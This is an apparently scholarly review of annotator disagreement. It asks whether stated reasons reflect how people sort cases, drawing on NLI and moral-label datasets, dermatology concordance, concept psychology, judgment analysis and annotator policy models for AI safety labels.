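Schouten and colleagues found that apparent disagreements among the annotators often came from different but defensible interpretations of a comment. A mismatch in such detailed answers therefore doesn't show that either annotator made a mistake.

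Annotators skipped the detailed questions if they thought a comment was neither potentially toxic nor a counterargument to the previous comment. The dataset can therefore show when two people had different reasons for flagging a comment, but usually not when they had different reasons for letting it pass. For example, one might have missed an insult that the other took as a joke.

### Moral categories

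The labels in *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) are moral judgments. Annotators read tweets and chose up to three of ten categories, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, starting with the most prominent. They then highlighted the words that supported each choice. The dataset has 3,000 tweets in four languages, but only the Portuguese tweets, about a third of the total, had two annotators.

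Those two annotators had a kappa above 0.6 for every category, and above 0.8 for four of them (loyalty, subversion, degradation and "non-moral"). The overlap between their highlights, measured as IoU (which the paper calls Jaccard similarity), was 0.59 for the first choice, 0.63 for the second and 0.55 for the third. Both sets of scores had improved after the annotators discussed the task and cleared up misunderstandings about it.

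IoU and kappa aren't on comparable scales, so the IoU figures can't be read as lower than the kappas. The F1 scores are more informative because they suggest that overlap varied a lot, with the annotators marking nearly the same words in some tweets and very different words in others. If every tweet had an IoU of 0.59, F1 for the first choice would be 0.74, but Trager and colleagues report 0.69.

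Some of the mismatches may be between highlights for different labels. The paper doesn't say that highlights were compared only where the categories matched. If one annotator ranked harm first and betrayal second, and the other did the reverse, matching up their first choices would compare one annotator's highlights for harm with the other's for betrayal.

The guidelines also discouraged annotators from using the same words for more than one category. This works for a tweet that complains about false accusations and then calls liberals mentally ill, because separate phrases support "cheating" and "degradation." But when a single phrase supports both, two annotators who understand it identically can assign it to different categories.

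### Skin cancer

The clearest example outside NLI comes from medicine. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists examined magnified images of 204 skin lesions. They looked for six signs of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and for one feature that counts against it, a pigment network.

The dermatologists agreed almost perfectly on which lesions were cancerous, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.908. (The abstract gives 0.990, but the average for pairs of dermatologists, 0.9075, supports the lower figure.) With only two possible diagnoses, this means that pairs of dermatologists matched at least 95% of the time. Because their diagnoses so rarely differed, comparing signs on all 204 lesions is very nearly the same as comparing reasons only where the labels match.

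Agreement on the signs was much lower. The last column below shows the average kappa for the three pairs that exclude the fourth dermatologist, who often disagreed with the others.

| Sign | Lesions where dermatologist 1 saw it | Kappa, all four | Average kappa without dermatologist 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching blood vessels | 102 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Ulceration | 72 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Blue-gray ovoid nests | 63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
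| Multiple blue-gray globules | 33 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Maple-leaf pattern | 28 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Spoke-wheel pattern | 12 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Pigment network (counts against cancer) | 16 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The fourth dermatologist accounts for nearly all the disagreement about pigment networks, but not the disagreement about spoke-wheel patterns. Spoke-wheel patterns were rare, which tends to lower kappa. Silva-Clavería and colleagues also suggest that dermatologists who have found a clear sign of cancer may miss subtler ones that they don't need for the diagnosis.

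Disagreement about signs extends beyond these four. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), the observers rated 200 images, and the kappas for individual features ranged from 0.04 to 0.46, according to Silva-Clavería and colleagues.

*MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (Matas, Serrano and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Seville group, explains how dermatologists can agree on the diagnosis even when they list different signs. Any one of the six signs is enough to diagnose the cancer if there is no pigment network. Suppose a lesion has three signs, and two dermatologists each notice each sign 70% of the time, independently. Each will notice at least one sign 97% of the time, so they will give the same diagnosis about 95% of the time. They will agree on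 whether a given sign is present 58% of the time, so they will list exactly the same signs only about 20% of the time (0.58³).

This may also mean that some of the agreement on diagnosis comes from the rule itself. The 2024 paper describes asking the dermatologists to record signs, not a separate diagnosis, and Matas and colleagues use the rule to convert those signs into diagnoses. If the earlier diagnoses were also calculated this way, the kappa of 0.908 reflects how much the rule tolerates differences in signs as much as how well the dermatologists agree. Still, the positive diagnoses were usually right. All four dermatologists had called each of the 91 biopsied lesions cancerous, and 88 were.

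Silva-Clavería and colleagues trained one version of an AI tool to detect the signs using the first dermatologist's annotations and another using a consensus of all four. The two versions found the same set of signs in only 55.5% of the test images. The tool was 96.7% accurate at diagnosing the cancer and 82% accurate at identifying the signs, but the second figure depends on whose annotations count as correct, because a biopsy can't show which annotations are right.

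### Different concepts or different amounts of text?

Low overlap can mean that two annotators relied on different things, or only that one of them marked more text. If one annotator highlights a one-word slur and another highlights the eight-word clause that contains it, their IoU is 1/8. Two annotators who highlight five words and four words, with one word in common, also have an IoU of 1/8. The share of the shorter highlight that falls inside the longer one distinguishes these cases, since it is 100% for the first pair and 25% for the second.

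Differences in rationale length could explain some of the gaps between social groups. If two groups each marked 35% of the words at random, their F1 would be about 0.35. If one of them marked only 25%, it would fall to about 0.29, even though both were still marking at random. Length explains much less in the human rights cases, where the experts mostly marked different passages. A more likely cause there is uncertainty about which complaint they were supposed to be assessing.

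But annotators who highlight different amounts of text can also have different concepts of hate speech. One who highlights only a slur may think the word makes any post hateful. One who highlights the whole clause may object to what it claims about a group, and would still object if the post used a polite word. Replacing the slur with a neutral term would help show whether the two differ in their concepts or only in how much they like to highlight.

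The dermatologists chose from a fixed list of signs, so the amount of text they marked can't explain their disagreement. Their disagreement also doesn't show that they have different concepts of the disease, because they could all accept that one sign is enough and differ only in which signs they notice. They would then disagree about the diagnosis mainly when a lesion has a single, subtle sign, such as a faint spoke-wheel pattern, that some of them miss.

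## Do the reasons people state match the way they sort cases?

Comparing annotators' reasons is only worthwhile if the reasons are related to how the annotators label items. If Ruth says she calls statements deceptive because they are false, she should label true statements differently. Psychologists have tested for this link, mostly with everyday categories such as sports and vegetables, and have found it surprisingly weak.

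### Typical examples and important features

People disagree systematically about what counts as a sport. In a 2013 study by Verheyen and Storms, one group of people counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time, while another group did the reverse. The first group may define sport by skill and the second by exercise, but Verheyen and Storms didn't ask either group which features mattered.

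Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, asked people about both examples and features. They reasoned that if two people agree more than most about which sports are typical, they should also agree more than most about what is important in a sport. Their first study, with students in Sicily, had five steps:

1. Each student rated 12 examples from each of six categories for how typical they were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The sports included hiking, darts and kite flying.
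2. The student also rated how important 12 features were for deciding whether something belongs in the category. For sports, these included "produces sweat" and "requires specific skills."
3. Two weeks later, the students did both tasks again.
4. For every pair of students, the researchers correlated the two sets of typicality ratings to measure how similarly the pair judged examples. They did the same with the importance ratings.
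5. They checked whether pairs who were more alike in one task were also more alike in the other.

After exclusions, there were 20 students, who formed 190 pairs.

| Correlation between | Typicality | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings, two weeks apart | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Two different people's ratings | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Pairs' similarity in the first session and in the second | 0.28 | 0.33 |

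The students' ratings matched their own earlier ratings much better than they matched anyone else's, so the students had fairly stable personal views about both examples and features. The last row shows that pairs of students whose ratings were similar in the first session tended to have similar ratings in the second.

But pairs of students who agreed about which examples were typical were no more likely to agree about which features were important. Within a category, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity averaged only 0.07. Careless students can produce a slight correlation on their own, because their ratings resemble nobody else's in either task. To measure this effect, Hampton and Passanisi compared similarity in typicality ratings for one category, such as fish, with similarity in importance ratings for another, such as sports. That correlation averaged 0.09, so the 0.07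 within categories isn't evidence of a link.

Five students excluded on suspicion of copying show why the baseline is necessary. One pair's typicality ratings had correlated at 0.98 or higher in five of the six categories. Including these students would have raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.15, but also the baseline to 0.17.

Hampton and Passanisi report similar results for four other samples:

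| Sample | Main difference from Study 1 | People | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | | 20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Study 2A | Tasks two weeks apart, each done once | 29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Study 2B | Same as 2A | 28 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Study 3 | Rankings instead of ratings, clearer instructions | 23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Study 4 | Done in London in the 1980s with ten categories | 25 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

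The only sign of a link is in Study 3, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Across the four Sicilian samples, the correlation within a category was on average 0.007 above the baseline, with a standard error of 0.046. The true difference could therefore be as large as about 0.1, which would still be small.

### Could the studies have missed a link?

Hampton and Passanisi chose examples of middling typicality because people agree too much about the clearest ones. This made some of the lists rather uniform. In Study 1, for example, the average ratings for sciences ranged only from 4.6 for archaeology to 6.6 for astronomy. When examples differ so little, people's views about the features may have almost no effect on how they rank the examples.

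The researchers checked how well the 12 features predicted typicality in general. Across a broad set of 24 examples per category, the correlation between how many of the features an example had and how typical it was averaged 0.80. They treat this as the crucial figure because it shows that the features were relevant to the concepts. But the students in Studies 1 and 2 rated a narrower set of examples, for which the correlation averaged 0.52 and was only 0.14 for vegetables and 0.19 for science. In those two categories, a link would have been very hard to detect even if there was one.

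This objection doesn't explain the results for sports. The features predicted typical sports well in every Sicilian sample (0.72 in Studies 1 and 2, and 0.92 in Study 3), yet the correlation for sports was below its baseline in all four. Study 4 also found nothing, even though its lists were much more varied, with "furniture" ranging from beds to transistor radios.

A feature can also be important without helping to distinguish between examples. In the weighted-feature model described earlier, an example's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Suppose one person gives "contains vitamins" a weight of 5 and another gives it a weight of 1. Garlic, potatoes and artichokes all contain vitamins, so the higher weight adds four points to each one's score and doesn't change their ranking. The two people disagree about how important the feature is, but their typicality ratings can't reveal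 this.

Noise also weakened the correlations, because pairs' similarity scores varied between sessions. In Study 1, the scores averaged over the two sessions had a reliability of 0.43 for typicality and 0.49 for importance. Even a perfect link would therefore be expected to produce a correlation of only √(0.43 × 0.49) = 0.46, and a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.09.

Djalal, Hampton and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization*, corrected the earlier results for noise and got an average correlation of 0.35. This is probably too high. The published tables give exactly this average when the correction uses single-session reliabilities and does not subtract the baseline, but the correlations came from two sessions averaged together. One of the 12 values behind the average is also slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true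 correlation. Using the two-session reliabilities and subtracting the baseline gives about −0.04 for Study 1 and 0.18 for Study 3.

Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, describes a later study that did find a weak link. In it, 188 students ranked both the examples and the features of one category before moving on to the next. With ordinary instructions, the correlation was 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, against a baseline of 0.16. These differences are not much larger than 0.09, Hampton's estimate of how much such correlations vary by chance.

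Other students in the study received instructions that explicitly connected the two tasks. For example, those who ranked features first then had to judge typicality by the features they had ranked most important. The correlation fell to 0.03 for sports and 0.24 for fish, against a baseline of 0.12, even though these instructions should have strengthened it.

Hampton suggests that people use different parts of memory to judge examples and features. They may judge examples by overall resemblance to typical members of the category, but judge features by trying to recall or construct a rule, perhaps from what they have heard or read about the value of sport. If annotators work the same way, they may choose a label because an item resembles others they have seen, then explain the choice with a general theory of the category.

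Experts' stated reasons don't necessarily match the way they sort cases. Hampton cites a 2009 survey in which Levitis, Lidicker and Freund questioned members of scientific societies that study behavior. The respondents often contradicted themselves about which features define "behavior" and which examples count as behavior.

### Predicting people's choices from their own reasons

Djalal and colleagues ran two new studies. They first used Hampton and Passanisi's method, which tests whether people with similar reasons make similar choices, and again found correlations close to zero. They then tested the same data more directly by asking whether each person's reasons predict that person's own choices.

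In their first study, 16 adults listed the properties of eight categories, including fruit, berries and bicycles, as if explaining the words to someone who didn't know them. They then picked out the members of each category from 15 pictures. Four other people judged which of the listed properties each pictured item had.

Suppose someone lists "sweet" and "grows on trees" for fruit. If all four judges say a banana is sweet and three say it grows on trees, the banana scores 4 + 3 = 7 for this person. The higher an item's score, the more likely the person should be to call it a fruit.

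People's lists predicted their choices, but this could simply mean that everyone lists sensible properties. Djalal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shuffling the choices so that each person's list was matched with somebody else's. In about 99% of the shuffles, lists had more weight in predicting the choices of the people who wrote them than in predicting other people's choices.

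However, the properties people did not list predicted their choices even better than the ones they did, with a weight of 2.02 compared with 0.87. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because each person listed only a few of the 39 to 53 properties the group produced for a category. Still, the result is what we would expect if people mention only some of the features they rely on.

The second study supports this explanation. Seventy-five people judged whether ready-made lists of 34 to 39 properties applied to insects, tools and sciences, then decided whether 24 examples belonged in each category. This time, the properties they accepted strongly predicted their choices (a weight of 2.11), while the ones they rejected had no reliable effect. In every shuffle, the properties people accepted also predicted their own choices better than other people's choices.

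People evidently recognize relevant features that they don't think to mention. An annotator who writes a one-sentence explanation is like a participant in the first study, so the explanation may leave out features that matter more than the ones it includes.

Djalal and colleagues offer several reasons why their direct test found a link that the comparison of pairs missed. One is that people may agree about which features matter but disagree about which examples have them. Two people could both think exercise is essential to sport but disagree about whether darts is exercise.

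*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the link between people's definitions and their choices is specific to the individual. In the study, 125 people defined nine concepts, including plant, jacket and chess, in 100 to 150 characters each. The same people chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of a concept. For "plant," they could choose an oak in a wild forest or an orchid in a pot.

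A program turned the definitions and descriptions into sentence embeddings, then predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their definition.

| Basis for prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% |
| Another person's definition | 60.6% |
| The person's own definition | 63.0% |
| The person's own answer to the same question | 89.3% |

Knowing anybody's definition provides 10.6 of the 13 percentage points by which a person's own definition beats chance. Only the other 2.4 points are personal. (The 95% confidence interval for this gap is 0.8 to 4.0 points.)

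The program's success with other people's definitions comes partly from questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. For one question about chess, it predicted the same answer for 115 of 118 people, and 112 people chose that answer. Individual differences in definitions may also matter more than the results suggest, because embeddings could miss subtle differences and people may have written something close to a dictionary definition instead of their own understanding.

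Durstewitz and Buehler also report that 65% to 73% of the variation in the distances between definitions reflects consistent differences between individuals, and they take this as support for the view that people have stable personal concepts. But each person defined each concept only once, and that definition was compared with everyone else's, so a single oddly worded sentence would make its author seem distant from the whole group. Asking people to define the concept again a few weeks later would help distinguish a stable concept from odd wording.

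A follow-up by Durstewitz (2026), also called *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, extends the method to free associations, the words that come to mind in response to a cue. Much larger datasets exist for these than for definitions.

### Different concepts behind the same word

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different concepts that people attach to a common word. They recruited 1,799 people and assigned each one an animal or a US politician. A person assigned "finch," for example, had to say whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, then answer the same kind of question about 35 other pairs. Each question appeared twice, and people repeated their first answer 88% of the time.

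A clustering program then grouped people who gave similar answers. It kept the number of groups small unless more groups predicted the answers substantially better. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found from similarity judgments | 5 to 13 per word | 9 to 19 per word |
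| Groups found from features | 6 to 11 per word | 6 to 16 per word |
| Chance that two people are in the same group (similarity judgments) | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

Marti and colleagues also estimated how many groups exist in the wider population, using a method ecologists developed to estimate the number of unseen species. The highest estimates were 50 groups for the similarity judgments and 66 for the features.

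The groups are patterns of answers, so they are weak evidence that there are a dozen concepts of a salmon. People may answer differently because they interpret "similar" differently. A seal is similar to a whale because both are mammals, and to a penguin because both live in cold water. Two people could know both facts and disagree only about which similarity they were asked to judge.

In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) found evidence of such general habits. They asked 80 people to choose between items from the same category and items related in some other way. People who favored biological class when comparing animals also tended to favor category when comparing objects, for example by matching a train with a motorcycle rather than a platform (a correlation of 0.33). A habit that applies to both animals and objects is not specific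 to a person's concept of one animal, such as a seal. These habits can still matter, because pairs of people with different habits communicated less successfully in a matching game.

Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures are hard to interpret because they can't be the share of matching answers. If a proportion *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people will match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5 whatever *p* is.

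The clearest result is that people don't realize how much others disagree with them. Marti and colleagues asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would answer each question the same way they did. The average guess was about two thirds whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%, and rose only when agreement was higher than that. So an annotator with an unusual interpretation of a label will probably assume it is the normal one and see no reason to mention it.

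Duan and Lupyan describe an example from survey research by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad. A US government survey asks people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. When the researchers asked what people had counted, 23% said only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% included any they had taken even one puff from. A pack-a-day smoker would answer yes under either interpretation, and someone who had never touched a cigarette would answer no. The answers would differ mainly for people who had often taken a few puffs without finishing the cigarette.

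### Reasons given after the fact

The studies so far rely on people's own reports of what matters to them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe why they made a choice, so they infer a plausible cause. In one demonstration, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

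The stocking study is less decisive than it seems. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) pointed out that position may have affected the shoppers' choices indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they could have been right to say they chose on perceived quality, even though the order shaped their perception. Similarly, a rater who tends to prefer whichever AI answer comes second could sincerely say it was clearer.

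Hampton and Passanisi found that people's importance ratings were just as reliable as their typicality ratings, and argue that limited self-knowledge therefore can't explain their results. This isn't convincing, because reliable ratings show that people have settled opinions about which features matter, but not that they use those features to judge examples. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general theories about causes, and someone with a stable theory will give stable answers even if the theory is wrong.

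Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about a situation often guessed the same reasons that participants gave. If two annotators give the same reason, they may both be offering the explanation anyone would think of.

Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people can explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed a swap justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

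The same thing can happen with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the statements people had rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of people missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position.

The workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations knowingly did something similar when they justified labels that somebody else had chosen. People are good at this, so a convincing explanation is not strong evidence of how the annotator reached the label. But choice blindness doesn't show that most ordinary explanations are invented, because annotators usually still have the item in front of them and nobody has switched their label.

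People can also stick to a judgment after running out of reasons for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. In a 2000 study, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people said this was wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional damage, both of which the story rules out. When the interviewer pointed this out, many still said it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

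Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that people often don't believe the story's assurances. Someone who doubts that the siblings will escape harm has a good reason to disapprove, even if the interviewer refuses to accept it. When Royzman and colleagues accounted for these doubts and for the belief that incest is wrong in itself, they found very little dumbfounding.

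In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied that people who endorse a reason when offered it may not have based their judgment on it. The researchers looked for people who also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently in other situations. Few people met all three conditions when the reason was harm, and some dumbfounding remained.

Their standard is useful for annotation. When the VariErr annotators accepted one another's explanations, they met only the part of it that requires endorsement. It would be more informative to know whether they would have given the same reasons unprompted and followed them on other items.

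### Does asking for a reason change the label?

Asking for reasons can improve labels. For *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 judgments from crowdworkers on whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers also had to copy a short passage from the page to support their answer. These workers' judgments were more reliable, and once they had some practice, copying the passage took them almost no extra time.

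The requirement may have made workers read the page more carefully or discouraged people who were clicking at random. Either effect would improve the labels even if the passages were not the workers' real reasons.

Asking for reasons can also make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Ratings from students who weren't asked for reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the students who gave reasons focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, then changed their preferences to match.

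McDonnell and colleagues asked workers to find evidence on a page, while the students had to explain their reactions to the taste of jam. Judging whether a page is relevant probably involves looking for evidence anyway, so asking for it doesn't change the task much. Judging whether an AI's reply is pleasant or condescending may be more like tasting jam, so asking for reasons could change that task more.

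Researchers therefore can't assume that labels collected with explanations match the labels the same people would have given without them. Asking for explanations may partly explain why LiveNLI annotators disagreed on some items that five earlier annotators had labeled unanimously, although using more annotators would also have uncovered some disagreement. Collecting the label before mentioning the explanation would help only with the first few items, because annotators would soon expect to be asked for one.

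### What stated reasons show about concepts

When two annotators give different reasons for a label, they may have different concepts. Or they may rely on the same features but mention different ones, which could have happened in Djalal and colleagues' first study.

Two annotators who give the same reason may share a concept, or they may both be repeating a familiar definition that neither uses to sort cases. For example, both could write that hate speech attacks a group but label posts by whether they contain a slur.

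Stated reasons are still evidence, and a made-up example shows how much they might be worth. Suppose half of all pairs of annotators who agree on a label use the same criterion. Pairs with the same criterion give matching reasons 60% of the time, and pairs with different criteria do so 40% of the time. If a pair's reasons match, the probability that they share a criterion rises from 50% to 60%:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

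If their reasons differ, it falls to 40%.

Matching reasons on ten items in a row would raise the probability to about 98% if each item were independent evidence. But two annotators who both habitually point to omissions will keep giving matching reasons whether or not omissions decide their labels, so ten matches could provide little more evidence than one.

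## Can labels alone show whether annotators use the same criteria?

Because people's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to how they sort cases, psychologists have long tried to work out people's criteria from their judgments instead. Their main method, judgment analysis (also known as policy capturing), has four steps:

1. Choose some cues, the features of an item that a judge may rely on, and score every item on each one.
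2. Have each person judge the same items.
3. Run a regression for each person, which finds the weights on the cues that best predict that person's judgments.
4. Compare the weights.

The weights estimate the person's judgment policy, which is how they weigh and combine cues. A researcher studying Ruth and Ivan would score each dealer's statement on how false it is and how much the dealer meant to mislead, then see which score better predicts each person's labels. Ruth and Ivan wouldn't have to explain their labels, but someone would still have to judge what the dealers intended.

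Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, trace the method to a 1955 article by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and describe several tests of it. In a 1976 study of how 16 insurance managers chose salespeople, each case file had 66 cues. On cases held out of the fitting, the correlation between a manager's predicted and actual judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Holding cases out is essential with so many cues, because a regression with 66 cues and 200 cases would produce a correlation of about 0.58 on the cases used to fit it even if the manager had judged at random.

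In another study, 40 accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers. Eleven of them later tried to pick out their own fitted weights from a table of all 40 students' weights. Seven succeeded, whereas guessing would most likely have produced no successes.

Fitted weights can also predict better than stated ones. In a 1978 study, 40 faculty members assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues and said how much each factor mattered to them. For all 40, the fitted weights predicted their decisions on new profiles better than their stated weights did.

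Fitted policies evidently capture something stable about a person. They don't show that the person judges by computing a weighted sum, because a regression can reproduce judgments reached in another way.

### The lens model equation

Researchers in this tradition compare two people's judgments with the lens model equation. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give it as:

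r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

- r is the correlation between the two people's judgments.
- G is the correlation between the judgments that their two fitted policies predict.
- R₁ and R₂ show how closely each person's judgments follow that person's own fitted policy, where 1 means no deviations.
- C is the correlation between the two people's deviations from their fitted policies.

The first term is the agreement that the fitted policies account for, and the second is the remaining agreement. Suppose two more raters, Maya and Leo, both judge the dealers' statements only by how false they are, so G is 1. They apply this policy inconsistently, and each has an R of 0.8. If their deviations are random, C is 0 and r is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

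Now suppose they both also react to how pushy a dealer sounds, which the researcher didn't score. If this accounted for all their deviations and affected them identically, C would be 1. The second term would add 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and r would be 1.

Doherty and colleagues leave out the second term because it is usually small, and treat 1 − R² as a measure of inconsistency. This is reasonable if the researcher has scored all the cues that matter. Otherwise, a person who relies on an unscored cue every time will look inconsistent.

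### False agreement and false disagreement

People can make the same judgments using different criteria, which is called false agreement, or different judgments using the same criteria, which is called false disagreement. Dhami and Olsson cite a 1985 paper by Hammond and Grassia for the two terms and attribute both problems to people applying their policies inconsistently. Inconsistency explains false disagreement, but false agreement can also arise between perfectly consistent people if the different cues they use usually lead to the same judgment.

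To compare the two problems, suppose that judgments of how deceptive a statement is follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that each person labels the top half "deceptive." The share of items on which two people choose the same label then depends only on the correlation between their judgments:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians, so a correlation of 1 gives 100% agreement and a correlation of 0 gives 50%.

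Ruth judges only by falsehood and Ivan only by intent, and both are perfectly consistent. If the two cues correlate at 0.9, so do Ruth and Ivan's judgments, and they agree on 86% of labels (kappa 0.71). Maya and Leo share a policy, but their judgments correlate at only 0.64, so they agree on 72% (kappa 0.44). Anyone who saw only the labels would probably conclude that Ruth and Ivan share a concept of deception and that Maya and Leo don't.

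Changing the batch of statements changes the result:

| Correlation between falsehood and intent | Ruth and Ivan agree | Maya and Leo agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 72% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 72% |

The correlation would be negative in a batch consisting mostly of honest mistakes and true statements meant to mislead. Ruth and Ivan would agree on less than half of that batch, even though neither has changed their criteria.

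G compares two policies' predictions on a particular batch of items, although Dhami and Olsson describe it as a measure of how similar the policies themselves are. In the first row of the table, Ruth and Ivan have a G of 0.9 but use none of the same cues. Researchers have to look at the weights to see this difference, because the equation doesn't show it.

### Agreement between people who share no cues

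Ruth and Ivan are an extreme case, because most people use more than one cue. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu derived a formula for the correlation between two judges from the weights the judges give the cues, the judges' inconsistency and the correlations among the cues. They found that the correlations among the cues are central.

Suppose one judge consistently gives falsehood twice as much weight as intent, and another consistently does the reverse. By this formula, they will agree on 80% of labels when the cues are uncorrelated and on 95% when the cues correlate at 0.9. With 95% agreement, few people would ask whether the judges had different priorities.

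Judges also agree more when each uses more cues. For example, two judges might draw on ten cues that all correlate with one another at 0.5, with one judge averaging five cues and the other averaging the remaining five. Their judgments would correlate at 0.83 and they would agree on 81% of labels, compared with 67% if each used only one of their cues. This happens because averaging reduces the variation specific to each cue and keeps the variation that all the cues share.

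Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which medical experts' judgments had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79. The ten-cue example shows that judges who share no criteria could produce correlations just as high, though these experts may well have shared most of theirs.

Laboratory experiments have produced this kind of agreement. In the standard design that Dhami and Olsson describe, a researcher trains two people separately to rely on different cues. The two then work together on new problems. For each one, they make individual judgments, discuss any disagreement until they settle on a joint answer, and privately reconsider their original judgments. If the problem has a correct answer, the researcher tells them what it is.

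Brehmer (1975) found that people agreed more when cues were correlated than when they weren't, even though they did less to make their policies similar. Citing Mumpower and Hammond (1974), Dhami and Olsson suggest that correlated cues let people succeed without changing their policies much. Someone who relies on the wrong cue still gets most answers right, so they have little reason to change.

The same could happen when a project tests its annotators on items with known answers. If the correct label depended on intent, Ruth could ignore intent and still score 86% on a batch where the cues correlate at 0.9.

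Correlated cues may also make people more consistent. In *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, Schmitt and Dudycha (1975) gave 80 psychology students tasks with two cues. Students whose cues were positively correlated applied their strategies more consistently. Greater consistency would raise R₁ and R₂ in the lens model equation, so label agreement could increase even if the students' policies were no more alike.

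In earlier experiments, Brehmer found the opposite problem, false disagreement. As people worked together, their policies became more similar, but they still disagreed about as much. They gave up their old policies faster than they learned to apply new ones, so their judgments became less consistent.

Suppose G rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while each person's R falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The correlation between their judgments only drops from 0.41 to 0.39, and they agree on about 63% of labels both times. According to Brehmer, people in this position can't find a systematic difference that explains their disagreements, so they start to suspect each other's motives.

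### Annotator Policy Models

A job offer has obvious cues, such as salary and location, but a conversation with a chatbot doesn't. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) extended the general approach to text. Their Annotator Policy Models predict an annotator's "safe" and "unsafe" labels from the concepts in a text.

The researchers started with BeaverTails, a large dataset of questions to an AI system and its answers. They had GPT-4o, a language model, list the safety-relevant words and phrases in each text, then removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 concepts. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition." Another program marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average.

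The concepts should record what is in the text without saying whether it is harmful. That way, if two annotators see the same mention of a weapon and only one calls the text unsafe, the difference will show up in their fitted policies. Oesterling and colleagues tried two simple types of model:

- Non-negative logistic regression gives each concept a weight of zero or more. A text is unsafe if the weights of its concepts add up to enough.
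- Rules in disjunctive normal form list combinations of concepts, such as "weapon AND instructions" OR "drug AND dosage." A text is unsafe if it matches any of them.

Both treat a text as safe unless something in it counts against it, and neither lets a concept make a text safer. This excludes silly rules like "a text is safe if it mentions food," but it also prevents the regression from directly representing an annotator who excuses violence in fiction, which would require a negative weight on "fiction."

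Most of the tests used AI models as the annotators:

| Test | Whose labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new labels, BeaverTails | Five AI models | 71% to 83% correct |
| Predicting new labels, BeaverTails | People (the dataset's original labels) | 90% to 91% correct |
| Predicting new labels, WildGuardMix (a second safety dataset) | Five AI models | 74% to 80% correct |
| Predicting new labels, WildGuardMix | People (the dataset's original labels) | 76% to 77% correct |
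| Recovering a known difference | GPT-4o with two sets of instructions | Difference recovered |
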